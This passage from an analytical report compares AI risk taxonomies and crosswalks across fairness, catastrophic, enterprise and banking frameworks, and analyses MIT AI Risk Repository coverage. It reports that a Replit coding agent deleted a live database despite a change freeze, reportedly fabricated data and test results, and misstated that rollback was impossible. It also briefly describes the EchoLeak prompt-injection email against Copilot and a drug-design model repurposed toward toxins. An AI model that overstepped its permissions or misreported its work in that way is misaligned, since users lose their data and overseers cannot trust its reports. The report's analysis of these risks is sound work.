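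The auditor also has to define the groups in advance. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The problem would have looked smaller if they had only calculated error rates for women as a whole and for darker-skinned people as a whole. An employer that doesn't record disability cannot calculate an error rate for applicants with a stammer.

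These audits usually examine one system at a time. If many employers buy the same model, they may all reject the same people, and no single employer's figures would reveal it. Shelby and colleagues' list does include societal harms that extend beyond one system and need not come from any single incident, such as flash crashes, in which automated trading makes prices collapse within minutes. But the weakening of a democracy has no measure equivalent to the false rejection rate, so a fairness list can include a category for this kind of hazard without a test that would detect it.

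### Catastrophic risk: causes of large-scale harm

Catastrophic-risk specialists decide what to include mainly by the size of the possible harm, and they often classify risks by cause. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe four sources of catastrophe:

- Malicious use, where people deliberately use AI to cause widespread harm.
- An AI race, where competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them.
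- Organisational risks, such as an accident at a developer with a poor safety culture.
- Rogue AIs, which pursue goals that people cannot correct.

In one example of malicious use cited by catastrophic-risk specialists, researchers in 2022 changed a model for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. The model generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. The experiment hurt nobody, and a fairness auditor would have had no outcomes to compare, but it belongs on a catastrophic-risk list because a terrorist could use the same method.

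A single disaster can come from more than one of the four sources. If a company neglected security because it was racing a rival, and terrorists stole its model and used it to build a weapon, three of the four sources would apply.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, avoid such overlaps by sorting harms according to who is accountable. Their entry condition is that AI technology has brought about harm on the scale of a whole society. Then they go through a series of questions:

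1. Is there a unified group that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm belongs to Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. If so, did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk of harm? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
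5. Were they acting mainly for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation, and if so, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Every possible answer leads to a type, so the taxonomy covers every societal-scale harm. In the notation introduced earlier, *f* is defined for exactly the hazards that lead to such a harm. Critch and Russell caution that covering every harm doesn't make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover them all.

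Type 1 includes the American flash crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, although the damage was largely reversible. It also includes an invented story in which employers use a program to predict whether applicants will be arrested. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them turn to theft. Police who use the same program arrest more of the unemployed, which makes the predictions look accurate.

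In both cases, nobody is primarily accountable, but a regulator would need quite different measures to deal with them. Type 1 is therefore partly a catch-all, and Critch and Russell describe it as a hedge in case their other types miss something. A fairness specialist could list the hiring harm as soon as the program wrongly rejected a few people from one group, but *TASRA*'s entry condition excludes it until the cycle affects society at large.

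### Official lists for the most advanced models

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Developers who sign it agree to assess "systemic risks" from their most advanced models, and it specifies four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
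- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

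A biased hiring tool would probably fail the condition about capabilities, because even a fairly simple model can discriminate, which makes the risk hard to describe as specific to the most advanced models. The code does list non-discrimination among the areas that developers should consider, and "discriminatory bias" among the possible sources of systemic risk. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that the AI Act does regulate employment systems, but under separate rules for high-risk uses, which the EU has postponed until December 2027.

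The code treats interactions between AI systems similarly. It lists collusion, conflict and poor coordination with other systems as sources of risk, but not as specified risks. Developers are therefore prompted to consider them, but have to work out which systemic risk they might lead to.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, has a different entry condition. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cover "emerging risks" at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do, and divide them into three categories:

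| Category | Risks in the 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability problems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on the labour market; risks to human autonomy |

Some of these can be catastrophic, but others, such as scams that use cloned voices, often hurt one person at a time. The condition concerns the technology more than the severity of the harm.

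The *International AI Safety Report* also changed its list of risks between editions. The 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, and market concentration with its single points of failure. The 2026 edition has no section on any of them. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the focus after consultation, partly to complement broader assessments such as the one by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. It is reasonable for one report to leave a subject to another, and the omission does not mean that bias had become less dangerous. But a company that used the 2026 categories as a complete checklist would miss several risks that the 2025 edition covered.

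The two official lists use "systemic" differently. The EU code applies it to large-scale risks from very capable models, including loss of control. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction and use "systemic" for wider disruption, such as lost jobs.

### Small harms that add up

A severity threshold keeps specialists from spending their time on thousands of minor problems, but it can also exclude the early stages of a major one. The early version of New York's AI safety act set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. If 30 hospitals use similar diagnostic tools and each tool seriously injures four patients, the total is 120. No single hospital comes close to 100, so the case meets the threshold only if someone counts all the injuries as one event.

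More generally, let *s*ᵢ be the severity of harm *i* and *T* the threshold. The problem arises when

*s*ᵢ < *T* for every *i*, but *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ ≥ *T*.

An analyst can solve this with a rule for adding up related harms, but the rule has to specify which harms are related. A simple sum is also accurate only if the harms do not make one another worse.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh starts from the usual view of existential risk as the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential to thrive. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event would cause this, such as a superintelligent system turning against people. Toby Ord, a leading writer on the subject, excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum" from his definition of an existential catastrophe.

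Kasirzadeh proposes an accumulative hypothesis as an alternative. Many smaller disruptions from AI weaken a society's ability to recover, until some further shock causes a collapse that it would once have survived. She divides the process into stages:

1. Something goes wrong locally, such as an error in one company's model.
2. The effects spread to other systems and institutions that depend on it.
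3. They reinforce one another. For instance, surveillance may provoke resistance, which leads the government to increase surveillance.
4. The whole system passes a critical threshold, after which a modest shock is enough to bring it down.

Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and violations of rights combine into a "perfect storm". Fairness, privacy or security specialists might already list each of these risks. People usually distinguish such social risks from existential ones by their reach and by whether society can recover. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made this distinction in 2023 when he said that his worries differed from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, a social risk can be an early stage of an existential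 one.

The thought experiment shows that this is conceivable but doesn't show how likely it is. Societies also recover from many disruptions, and Kasirzadeh accepts that only some social risks have existential implications. It is hard in practice to tell which ones. She leaves others to set the critical threshold, and without it an analyst has no clear way to decide whether a case of fraud or bias belongs on a catastrophic-risk list. Still, her argument seems strong enough to reject Ord's condition as a test for what to monitor, because a slow collapse would be just as permanent as a sudden one.

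*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones. It counts the erosion of knowledge, concentrated power, mass unemployment, fixed values and human enfeeblement as accumulative.

### Enterprise risk: effects on an organisation's objectives

Enterprise-risk specialists define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, following ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk of any kind. The effect can be good, so an uncertain opportunity also counts as a risk. In practice, managers mostly record possible losses, and they include harm to outsiders when it could lead to a fine, a legal claim or a damaged reputation for the organisation.

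The difference affects how managers respond to risks as well as which ones they list. Under ISO 31000, a company may "treat" a risk by accepting it or transferring it, for example to an insurer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) omits both options from its discussion of ways to make AI safer, because neither reduces the harm itself.

The hiring tool shows how far the two amounts can diverge. Suppose each of the 75 qualified people whom it rejected loses $4,000 in earnings before finding another job. Their combined loss is $300,000. The employer's risk manager thinks there is a 5% chance of a successful lawsuit costing $400,000, so the entry in the company's risk register is

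0.05 × $400,000 = $20,000.

If the company then buys insurance against such lawsuits, its exposure falls further, while the applicants lose as much as before. A scandal, on the other hand, may cost a company far more than its victims lost. The register is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the tool does.

Companies may be paying for more of this harm. The trade newspaper American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The percentage is so high partly because there were few such cases in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. But a manager who put the probability of AI lawsuits near zero a few years ago would have to raise that estimate.

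### AI frameworks for organisations

Two newer frameworks extend risk assessment beyond a company's own losses. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first standard that lets companies get their AI management certified. It requires them to assess their AI risks and any large effect a system could have on individuals, groups or society. An employer following the standard should therefore consider the rejected applicants even if none of them is likely to sue.

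However, the certificate covers the organisation's procedures and doesn't approve any particular AI system. Under the standard, contracts, the law or the circumstances determine which risks are too high, so two certified companies could reach opposite decisions about the same hiring tool.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance organised around four functions: govern (setting up policies and responsibilities), map (identifying the context and risks), measure (assessing the risks) and manage (deciding what to do about them). The framework covers harm to people, organisations and wider systems such as the financial system. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI with twelve areas of risk, including help with making weapons, harmful bias and environmental damage.

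The NIST framework covers concerns from all six professions, not just corporate losses. But it doesn't tell a company how much risk to tolerate. The people who apply it set their own priorities, and they may rank harm to outsiders below harm to the business when the two compete. A table matching the framework's functions to the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 would not show where they had done this.

### Model risk in banks

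Banks have a more specific category called model risk. American regulators defined it in 2011 as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. They listed financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to a bank's reputation as possible results. The unit of analysis is the model, and even a sound model can create a risk if somebody uses it for the wrong purpose.

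In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 text. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. American Banker reports that the regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an agent that a bank uses to review the same loan applications.

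The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to the agent, and that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use these systems. A bank can record the agent in its register under technology or operational risk. But for now it loses the specialised guidance on testing and monitoring for the systems that its existing methods fit least well.

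### Losses that belong in two categories

Banks also have long experience with events that fit two risk categories. They must hold capital, a financial cushion against losses, for several kinds of risk, so they need to avoid counting a loss twice or leaving it out. Credit risk is the risk that a borrower will not repay. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The international rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), include legal risk in operational risk but exclude strategic and reputational risk. If a bank is fined over a discriminatory chatbot, the fine is therefore an operational loss, but any business lost to the bad publicity is not.

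Suppose a bank's lending software mistakes yearly incomes for monthly ones and approves loans that people cannot afford. When the borrowers default, the bank has a credit loss with an operational cause. The rules in the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* assign such losses as follows:

1. If the loss relates to credit risk and the bank has already accounted for it in its calculation of credit-risk capital, it leaves the loss out of its operational-loss data.
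2. If the loss relates to credit risk but is not in that calculation, the bank includes it in the operational-loss data.
3. If the loss relates to market risk, for instance because software placed the wrong trade, the bank treats it as operational.

The defaulted loans would normally fall under the first rule. The loss is then counted only once, but a software fault can look like ordinary bad lending. An earlier version of the rules, from 2006, had banks flag material losses of this kind in their internal operational-risk records. The people responsible for the software could then still find the case, and the loss was not counted twice.

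A similar arrangement could help with AI hazards that several professions share. One team would lead each case, and the others would record the part that concerned them. The arrangement is easier for banks, though, because they measure losses in both categories in money and a regulator can impose the rule. A privacy breach, a gap in error rates and a small chance of catastrophe have no common unit, and no single authority decides which comes first.

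The Basel rules also count only what the bank loses. The same faulty software might refuse loans to people whose income it underestimates. Unless they sue or the bank compensates them, the harm to them appears in neither set of data.

| | Fairness | Catastrophic risk | Enterprise risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of classification | A harm to people, usually from one system and across defined groups | A cause of catastrophe (Hendrycks and colleagues), a societal-scale harm sorted by accountability (Critch and Russell) or a risk from advanced models (the official lists) | An effect on an organisation's objectives, usually a loss; for model risk, a model and its use |
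| Entry condition | Usually, one group fares worse than another; Shelby and colleagues also include wider harms | Harm on a very large scale; for the official lists, a link to the most advanced capabilities | A possible effect on the organisation, though ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST also include effects on outsiders |
| Main lists and methods | Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, comparisons of group error rates | Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources, *TASRA*, the EU code, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, banks' model-risk guidance, risk registers |
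| AI example | A hiring tool rejects 25% of qualified Black applicants and 10% of qualified white ones | A model for designing medicines generates chemical weapons | Lending software misreads incomes and the borrowers default |
| What the condition shuts out | Harm that falls equally on everyone, or on groups that nobody has defined | Small harms that may add up or lead to larger ones | Harm to outsiders that costs the organisation nothing |

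## What is lost when one taxonomy is translated into another?

A company that wants a single overview of its AI risks has to combine lists that different professions wrote. Usually someone matches a category on one list to a category on another, then copies the cases across. Two events from the summer of 2025 show how much information this can lose.

### Two events on six lists

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database despite a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin was told he couldn't roll the database back, but he recovered the data by hand. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent had reportedly also produced fake data and test results. Replit's chief executive,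 Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was now automatically separating development databases from live ones.

The other event is EchoLeak, the crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data to an outsider. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished a patch in May, and the researchers published their findings in June. The GCVE (2025) vulnerability database shows that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, knew of no exploitation at that point.

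Kumar and colleagues distinguish the two systems by how independently each acted. They class the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each one, and Copilot as an assistant because the leak depended on a task that a user had started.

The table shows how both events fit into one list from each profession. An exact category describes this kind of event, a broader one also includes very different events, and a fragment covers only part of what happened. "Nothing" means that no category fits or that the event doesn't meet the list's condition for inclusion.

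| List | Replit deletion | Copilot attack |
|---|---|---|
| Security: OWASP's list for agents | Exact: Rogue Agents | Exact: Agent Goal Hijack |
| Privacy: Solove's taxonomy | Fragment: insecurity, for the executives' records only | Fragment: insecurity, for personal data but not for trade secrets |
| Reliability: Avizienis and colleagues' taxonomy | Broader: service failure | Broader: a design fault that an attacker can exploit |
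| Fairness: Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy | Nothing: no group fared worse, and lost business records fit no other type | Broader: interpersonal harm, which includes violations of privacy |
| Catastrophic risk: the EU code of practice | Nothing: the harm was far too small | Nothing: it would take an attack on a much larger scale |
| Enterprise risk: a company's risk register | Broader: operational failure | Broader: technology risk |

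Most of these placements are matters of judgement, and choosing a different list would change some of them. NIST's taxonomy of attacks would have no category for the Replit deletion, because there was no attacker. Under Kumar and colleagues' rules, the deletion might also count as Tool Misuse if the agent had permission to change the live database.

Specialists can disagree even when they use the same list and formula. Microsoft scored the severity of the Copilot flaw at 9.3 out of 10, while NIST's vulnerability database lists it at 7.5. One reason, according to the GCVE record, is that Microsoft rated the flaw as a small threat to data integrity and NIST rated it as no threat.

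The wrong answer about the rollback was arguably the most worrying part of the Replit case, because it could have stopped Lemkin from getting his data back. Kumar and colleagues' rule for Rogue Agents mentions deceptive behaviour, but a manager who reads "operational failure" in a risk register won't learn about the wrong answer or the freeze.

### How a crosswalk is built

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories or requirements of one framework to those of another. Someone who builds one carefully works roughly like this:

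1. Choose the two lists and note which version of each to use.
2. For each category on the source list, look for counterparts on the target list by comparing definitions, since the same name can cover different things.
3. Decide how the scopes of the two categories compare, and choose a type of match.
4. Record the date of the match and the reason for it.
5. Leave a category unmatched if it has no real counterpart.

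IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* includes an example of such a record, which matches IBM's own list of AI risks to the categories of a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Every entry has a type of match and a justification, and the whole set is dated.

The types come from SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies. In the main types below, *A* is the set of hazards the source category covers, and *B* is the set the target category covers.

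| Type of match | Scope | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | *A* = *B* | "Hallucination" in IBM's atlas and "confabulation" in NIST's generative AI profile, or very nearly |
| Broader | *A* ⊂ *B* | From NIST's "indirect prompt injection" to OWASP's "prompt injection" |
| Narrower | *A* ⊃ *B* | From OWASP's "prompt injection" to NIST's "indirect prompt injection" |
| Related | Neither contains the other | From IBM's "hallucination" to OWASP's "overreliance" |

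SKOS also has a "close" match, which IBM uses for concepts that are similar enough to link but not identical. The type of match matters when a company chains crosswalks, say from its own list to NIST's and from there to an ISO standard. Exact matches carry over from one end of the chain to the other, because *A* = *B* and *B* = *C* imply *A* = *C*, but related matches don't. For example, hallucination is related to overreliance, and overreliance is related to the loss of professional skills, but hallucination has little to do with the loss of skills.

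A vague match can lead to the wrong remedy. In *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), IBM's entry for hallucination lists both OWASP's overreliance and NIST's confabulation under "related risks". Confabulation is nearly a synonym for hallucination, but overreliance is something users do. A model can hallucinate without anyone believing it, and people can rely too much on a model whose answers are accurate but out of date. A company would reduce confabulation by improving the model or checking its output, and overreliance mainly by changing how its staff work.

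Taxonomies are harder to match when they sort risks by different principles. IBM's atlas groups risks by where they arise, such as a model's training data or its output. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* points out that this suits developers but makes the atlas harder to map to regulation, because regulators classify risks by the kind of harm. Discrimination, for example, may begin in the training data and show up in the output, so one legal category corresponds to entries in different parts of the atlas. Other harms have no obvious place in the system. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) gives the examples of effects on jobs, communities and the environment.

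Leaving a category unmatched can show what the other taxonomy lacks, and a forced match hides this. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) tried to fit 8,356 generated scenarios about AI agents at work, 222 reported incidents and 11 failures from a study of agents into an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks. It then looked for themes among the cases without a suitable match and added new categories, which produced a taxonomy with 15 main categories and 44 subcategories. However, a small language model matched the generated scenarios, and it may have accepted some poor fits that a person would have left unmatched.

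### Why a broader match cannot be reversed

The AI Incident Database uses software to label its records with categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The Replit deletion and an event at a Nevada hospital both got the label "lack of capability or robustness". *Incident 1374* (2026) describes the hospital event, in which a sepsis alert, reportedly from an AI system, triggered an urgent protocol that included intravenous fluids for an older patient on dialysis. A nurse objected that the fluids could dangerously overload the patient, and a doctor ordered a different treatment.

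The two records have identical labels in every field:

- The domain is AI system safety, failures and limitations.
- The subdomain is lack of capability or robustness.
- The main cause is the AI.
- The event happened after deployment.
- The outcome was unintentional.

But one event destroyed data and the other was a near miss that threatened a patient's life. They also need entirely different safeguards, since separating development databases from live ones does not protect people on dialysis. The database's record on IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that gave doctors treatment advice, is also assigned this subdomain.

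In mathematical terms, the translation is a function *g* from the source categories to the target categories, and here

*g*(deleted database) = *g*(wrong diagnosis) = lack of capability or robustness.

The translation *g* gives the same output for two different inputs, so it can't be reversed. Suppose a hospital group's log contains 40 wrong diagnoses and 10 deleted databases. After translation, it contains 50 cases of "lack of capability or robustness". Someone who sees only the translated log can't tell whether there were 0, 10 or 50 deletions, and so has no basis for deciding how much to spend on backups. Knowing that the match was "broader" doesn't help, because that shows only that some detail was lost.

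Narrower matches cause a different problem. In the notation from earlier, *f*₁(*h*) is hazard *h*'s category on the source list and *f*₂(*h*) its category on the target list. A perfect crosswalk would satisfy

*g*(*f*₁(*h*)) = *f*₂(*h*) for every hazard *h*,

so that translating the label always gave the same result as classifying the event afresh. Take two events that Kumar and colleagues' rules would put under Tool Misuse. In one, an attacker steers an agent into deleting files with a tool that it has permission to use. In the other, the agent deletes the files while tidying up. NIST's taxonomy has a place for the attack and none for the accident. The two events share a source category but need different treatment on the target list, so no choice of *g* is right for both. Somebody has to go back and read what happened.

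For this reason, it helps to keep the original description beside any translated label. The AI Incident Database does this, and one of its editors noticed that the Replit case resembled one in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, reportedly deleted a user's files. The site's automatic search for similar text was much less helpful. Its suggestions for the Replit record included incidents involving a security robot that fell into a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake.

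Official labels can also become broader over time. In August 2025, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed the Copilot flaw under "command injection", which is CWE-77 in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. By November 2026, the GCVE record listed it under CWE-74, the wider category of "injection", which also includes old-fashioned attacks on databases. The change may well have been an improvement, because the attack worked through text that a language model read and not through a conventional system command. But an analyst who counts cases by these codes will now find the Copilot flaw among attacks that need quite different defences.

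### When the clauses match but the duties differ

Companies also translate between sets of rules. A typical crosswalk places clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 beside the functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the articles of the EU AI Act. Dhiman argues that the three differ in ways no table of clauses can remove, although the layout suggests that a company complying with one has more or less complied with all of them.

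| | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding law, with fines of up to 7% of global turnover | Voluntary guidance without certification | Voluntary standard with certification |
| What it governs | AI systems, by their intended purpose, and the firms that supply or use them | The work of managing risk over a system's life | An organisation's management system |
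| How it treats risk | Fixed tiers, which depend largely on whether a use is on a list | Something to measure in context and reassess | A risk to the organisation, plus an assessment of the system's impact on people |

All three cover data quality, for instance, and Dhiman's crosswalk puts the relevant parts in one row: Article 10 of the Act, NIST's Map and Measure functions, and the data controls in an annex to the ISO standard. The row is a good guide to which documents a company should collect, but it becomes misleading if the company concludes that its general data policy satisfies Article 10, because the article concerns the data for one particular high-risk system.

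Overlooking differences in legal status can be a more expensive mistake. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only an organisation's procedures, so Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat one as proof of compliance with the EU AI Act. Once the EU has adopted harmonised standards under the Act, however, a company that follows one will be legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that the full list of these standards had still not appeared after its deadline.

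Dhiman uses a bank's credit-scoring system to show what happens when definitions of risk differ. The Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use. Suppose the bank follows the NIST framework, tests its system thoroughly, finds few errors and little difference between groups, and rates the remaining risk as low. A crosswalk that treated the two risk ratings as equivalent would label the system low-risk under the Act too, and the bank might then neglect the logging, documentation and human oversight that the Act will require. Averaging the two ratings to "medium" would misstate both the system's legal category and its test results.

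Conversely, a chatbot that gives people harmful advice about their debts could score badly in a NIST assessment even if its purpose isn't on any of the Act's lists.

Dhiman proposes recording each verdict separately but sharing the evidence. The bank could use the same bias tests, decision logs and model documentation for its certificate, its internal risk management and its legal duties, with links from each control to every clause it serves. He based the proposal on documents and has not tested it in any organisation. Nobody knows yet how much duplicate work it would save or how many gaps it would uncover. His warnings about crosswalks are better supported, because they follow from what the three texts require.

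### Crosswalks that software can read

A spreadsheet row often has room for little more than two categories, so some researchers store risks and their matches as networks of linked facts, which software can search.

Golpayegani and colleagues built two such resources around the EU AI Act. AIRO is an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of thing in a field and the relations between them. It has 56 kinds, such as "purpose", "risk source" and "risk control", and 61 relations. VAIR is a companion vocabulary of 402 more specific terms. The team drew on ISO standards where the Act did not define a concept. They attached the source to each definition, so a reader can check that "hazard" comes from an ISO risk vocabulary and "AI provider" from the Act.

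AIRO also reconciles the Act's focus on harm to people with ISO's definition of risk as an effect on objectives by separating "consequence" from "impact". A consequence is the direct outcome that affects objectives, and an impact is what that outcome does to individuals, groups, society or the environment. This lets a company record its own losses without leaving out the harm to others.

One example in the AIRO paper is the facial recognition system Uber used to check drivers' identities. Drivers whom the system failed to recognise twice in a row lost their contracts and licences, and the reported failures particularly affected ethnic minorities. A list of reliability risks would have a category for the failed recognition, and a list of fairness risks would have one for the unequal errors. An AIRO record can include both and link them to the system's use in employment.

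For the Replit deletion, an AIRO record might contain the following:

- **Purpose:** writing software
- **Risk source:** the agent's ability to change a live database
- **Consequence:** the deletion of the data
- **Impact:** lost work for Lemkin and disruption for the database's users
- **Risk control:** separate databases for development and live use

A record of the sepsis alert would differ on every line, so readers could easily tell the two events apart even though they have the same label in the MIT taxonomy.

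VAIR describes systems in much more detail than harms, with 118 purposes and 44 risk sources but only 4 consequences and 5 impacts. Someone who translated Shelby and colleagues' fairness taxonomy into VAIR would have to fit dozens of kinds of harm into those nine terms or add new ones, which the open licence allows. Golpayegani and colleagues say that a complete taxonomy was impractical without wider agreement. They modelled only three cases, one of them invented. Of the 63 works citing AIRO that they analysed, 22 had reused the ontology in some form. This is decent evidence that other people find it usable, but it doesn't show that their records are complete.

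IBM is one of the users. Bagehorn and colleagues describe open-source tools that join the company's risk atlas to other taxonomies in a single network. IBM's *Concepts* lists OWASP's risks for language models, the NIST framework and the MIT AI Risk Repository among its contents. A user can follow links from a risk in one taxonomy to similar risks in the others, and sometimes to tests or recommended actions. Each match has a type and a reason, so someone who disagrees with it can see what to dispute.

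Software can draw some conclusions from these links automatically. If indirect prompt injection is recorded as a kind of prompt injection, a search for prompt injection can return every indirect case too. But software can't sort the cases in a broad category into narrower ones unless someone recorded the difference. If the Replit deletion was entered only as "lack of capability or robustness", adding links would not recover the freeze or the wrong answer about the rollback. Software also can't check whether a match was sensible, and Bagehorn and colleagues still consider manual verification essential for compliance and audits.

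Matches need rechecking whenever one of the lists changes. IBM's entry for hallucination cites "overreliance" from version 1.1 of OWASP's list for language models. OWASP replaced overreliance in its 2025 edition with "misinformation", which is closer in meaning to hallucination. The version number in IBM's entry makes the outdated link easy to spot, but a person still has to read the new definition and decide whether "related" is the right kind of match.

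## Which risks do the published repositories cover least?

The label "lack of capability or robustness", which had to cover both a deleted database and a mistaken sepsis alert, comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository is also the best place to look for risks that published lists leave out, because it combines 74 such lists.

### How the MIT repository was compiled

Slattery and colleagues began on 4 April 2024 by searching Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for documents that combined AI with words such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and words such as "risk" or "hazard". The search, citations and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 documents. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their choices and put likely candidates first, and stopped once it no longer found anything relevant. The team then read 91 documents in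 full and kept 43.

The rules for including a document affect all the later counts. Each document had to propose its own classification of AI risks that applied across industries and places. The rules excluded works about a single sector, country, product or type of risk, and anything not in English.

Five team members copied the risks into a database word for word. Categories and subcategories each count as a risk, so "privacy risks" is one entry and "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" is another. A framework that divides its subject more finely therefore contributes more entries.

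To sort the entries, the team used a method called best-fit framework synthesis:

1. Choose the published taxonomy that seems to fit the material best.
2. Sort a sample of the risks into its categories.
3. Look for themes among the risks that don't fit, and add or change categories to make room for them.
4. Repeat until every relevant risk has a place.

They did this twice, because some frameworks described how risks arise and others described the hazards and harms themselves. The Causal Taxonomy is based on a 2016 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each of the three questions also has an "other" option.

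The Domain Taxonomy started from a 2022 list of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. The most common risks that did not fit these areas involved system failures, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance. The finished taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domain for "AI system safety, failures and limitations" is broad, covering misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, opaque models, the welfare of AI systems, and risks from several AI systems interacting.

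The repository has grown through recommendations from experts and the public. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the team added 13 frameworks in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025. The table shows the three stages for which Slattery and colleagues published coverage figures.

| | August 2024 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 43 | 65 | 74 |
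| Risks | 777 | 1,612 | 1,725 |
| Subdomains in the taxonomy | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| Average number of subdomains per document | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Fewest and most in one document | 2 and 16 | 1 and 20 (corrected) | 1 and 20 |
| Documents that mention multi-agent risks | No such category | 5% | 7% |
| Documents that mention AI welfare and rights | 2% | 3% | 3% |

In the April 2025 version, Slattery and colleagues gave the widest coverage by any document as both 19 of 24 subdomains and 70%, but 19 of 24 is 79%. The 70% seems to be left over from the first version, in which the most comprehensive document covered 16 of 23. The 19 is also wrong, because the 2024 framework by Gipiškis and colleagues has marks in 20 columns of the full table, but its total leaves out the column for multi-agent risks. For the same reason, a report entirely about multi-agent risks has a total of zero. The journal version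 corrects the range to 1 to 20, which agrees with the marks.

### The most and least common risks

So a typical framework covers a third of the subdomains. The next table shows the six most common subdomains and the five least common. It uses the April 2025 data, from 65 documents, because the journal article gives only a few figures for individual subdomains.

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of all risks |
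|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Compromise of privacy | 59% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 9% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 6% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 48% | 7% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 1% |
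| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | Under 1% |

The documents seem to cover unprompted harmful actions by AI agents much better than interactions between systems. Nearly half mention the closest subdomain, AI that pursues its own goals. The match is imperfect because an agent that deletes files while tidying up may have no goal of its own. That case could equally go under "lack of capability or robustness", which many documents also mention.

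The two least common subdomains both belong to the domain for system safety and failures. That domain appears in 75% of the documents, so someone who looked only at the seven domains would conclude that it was well covered.

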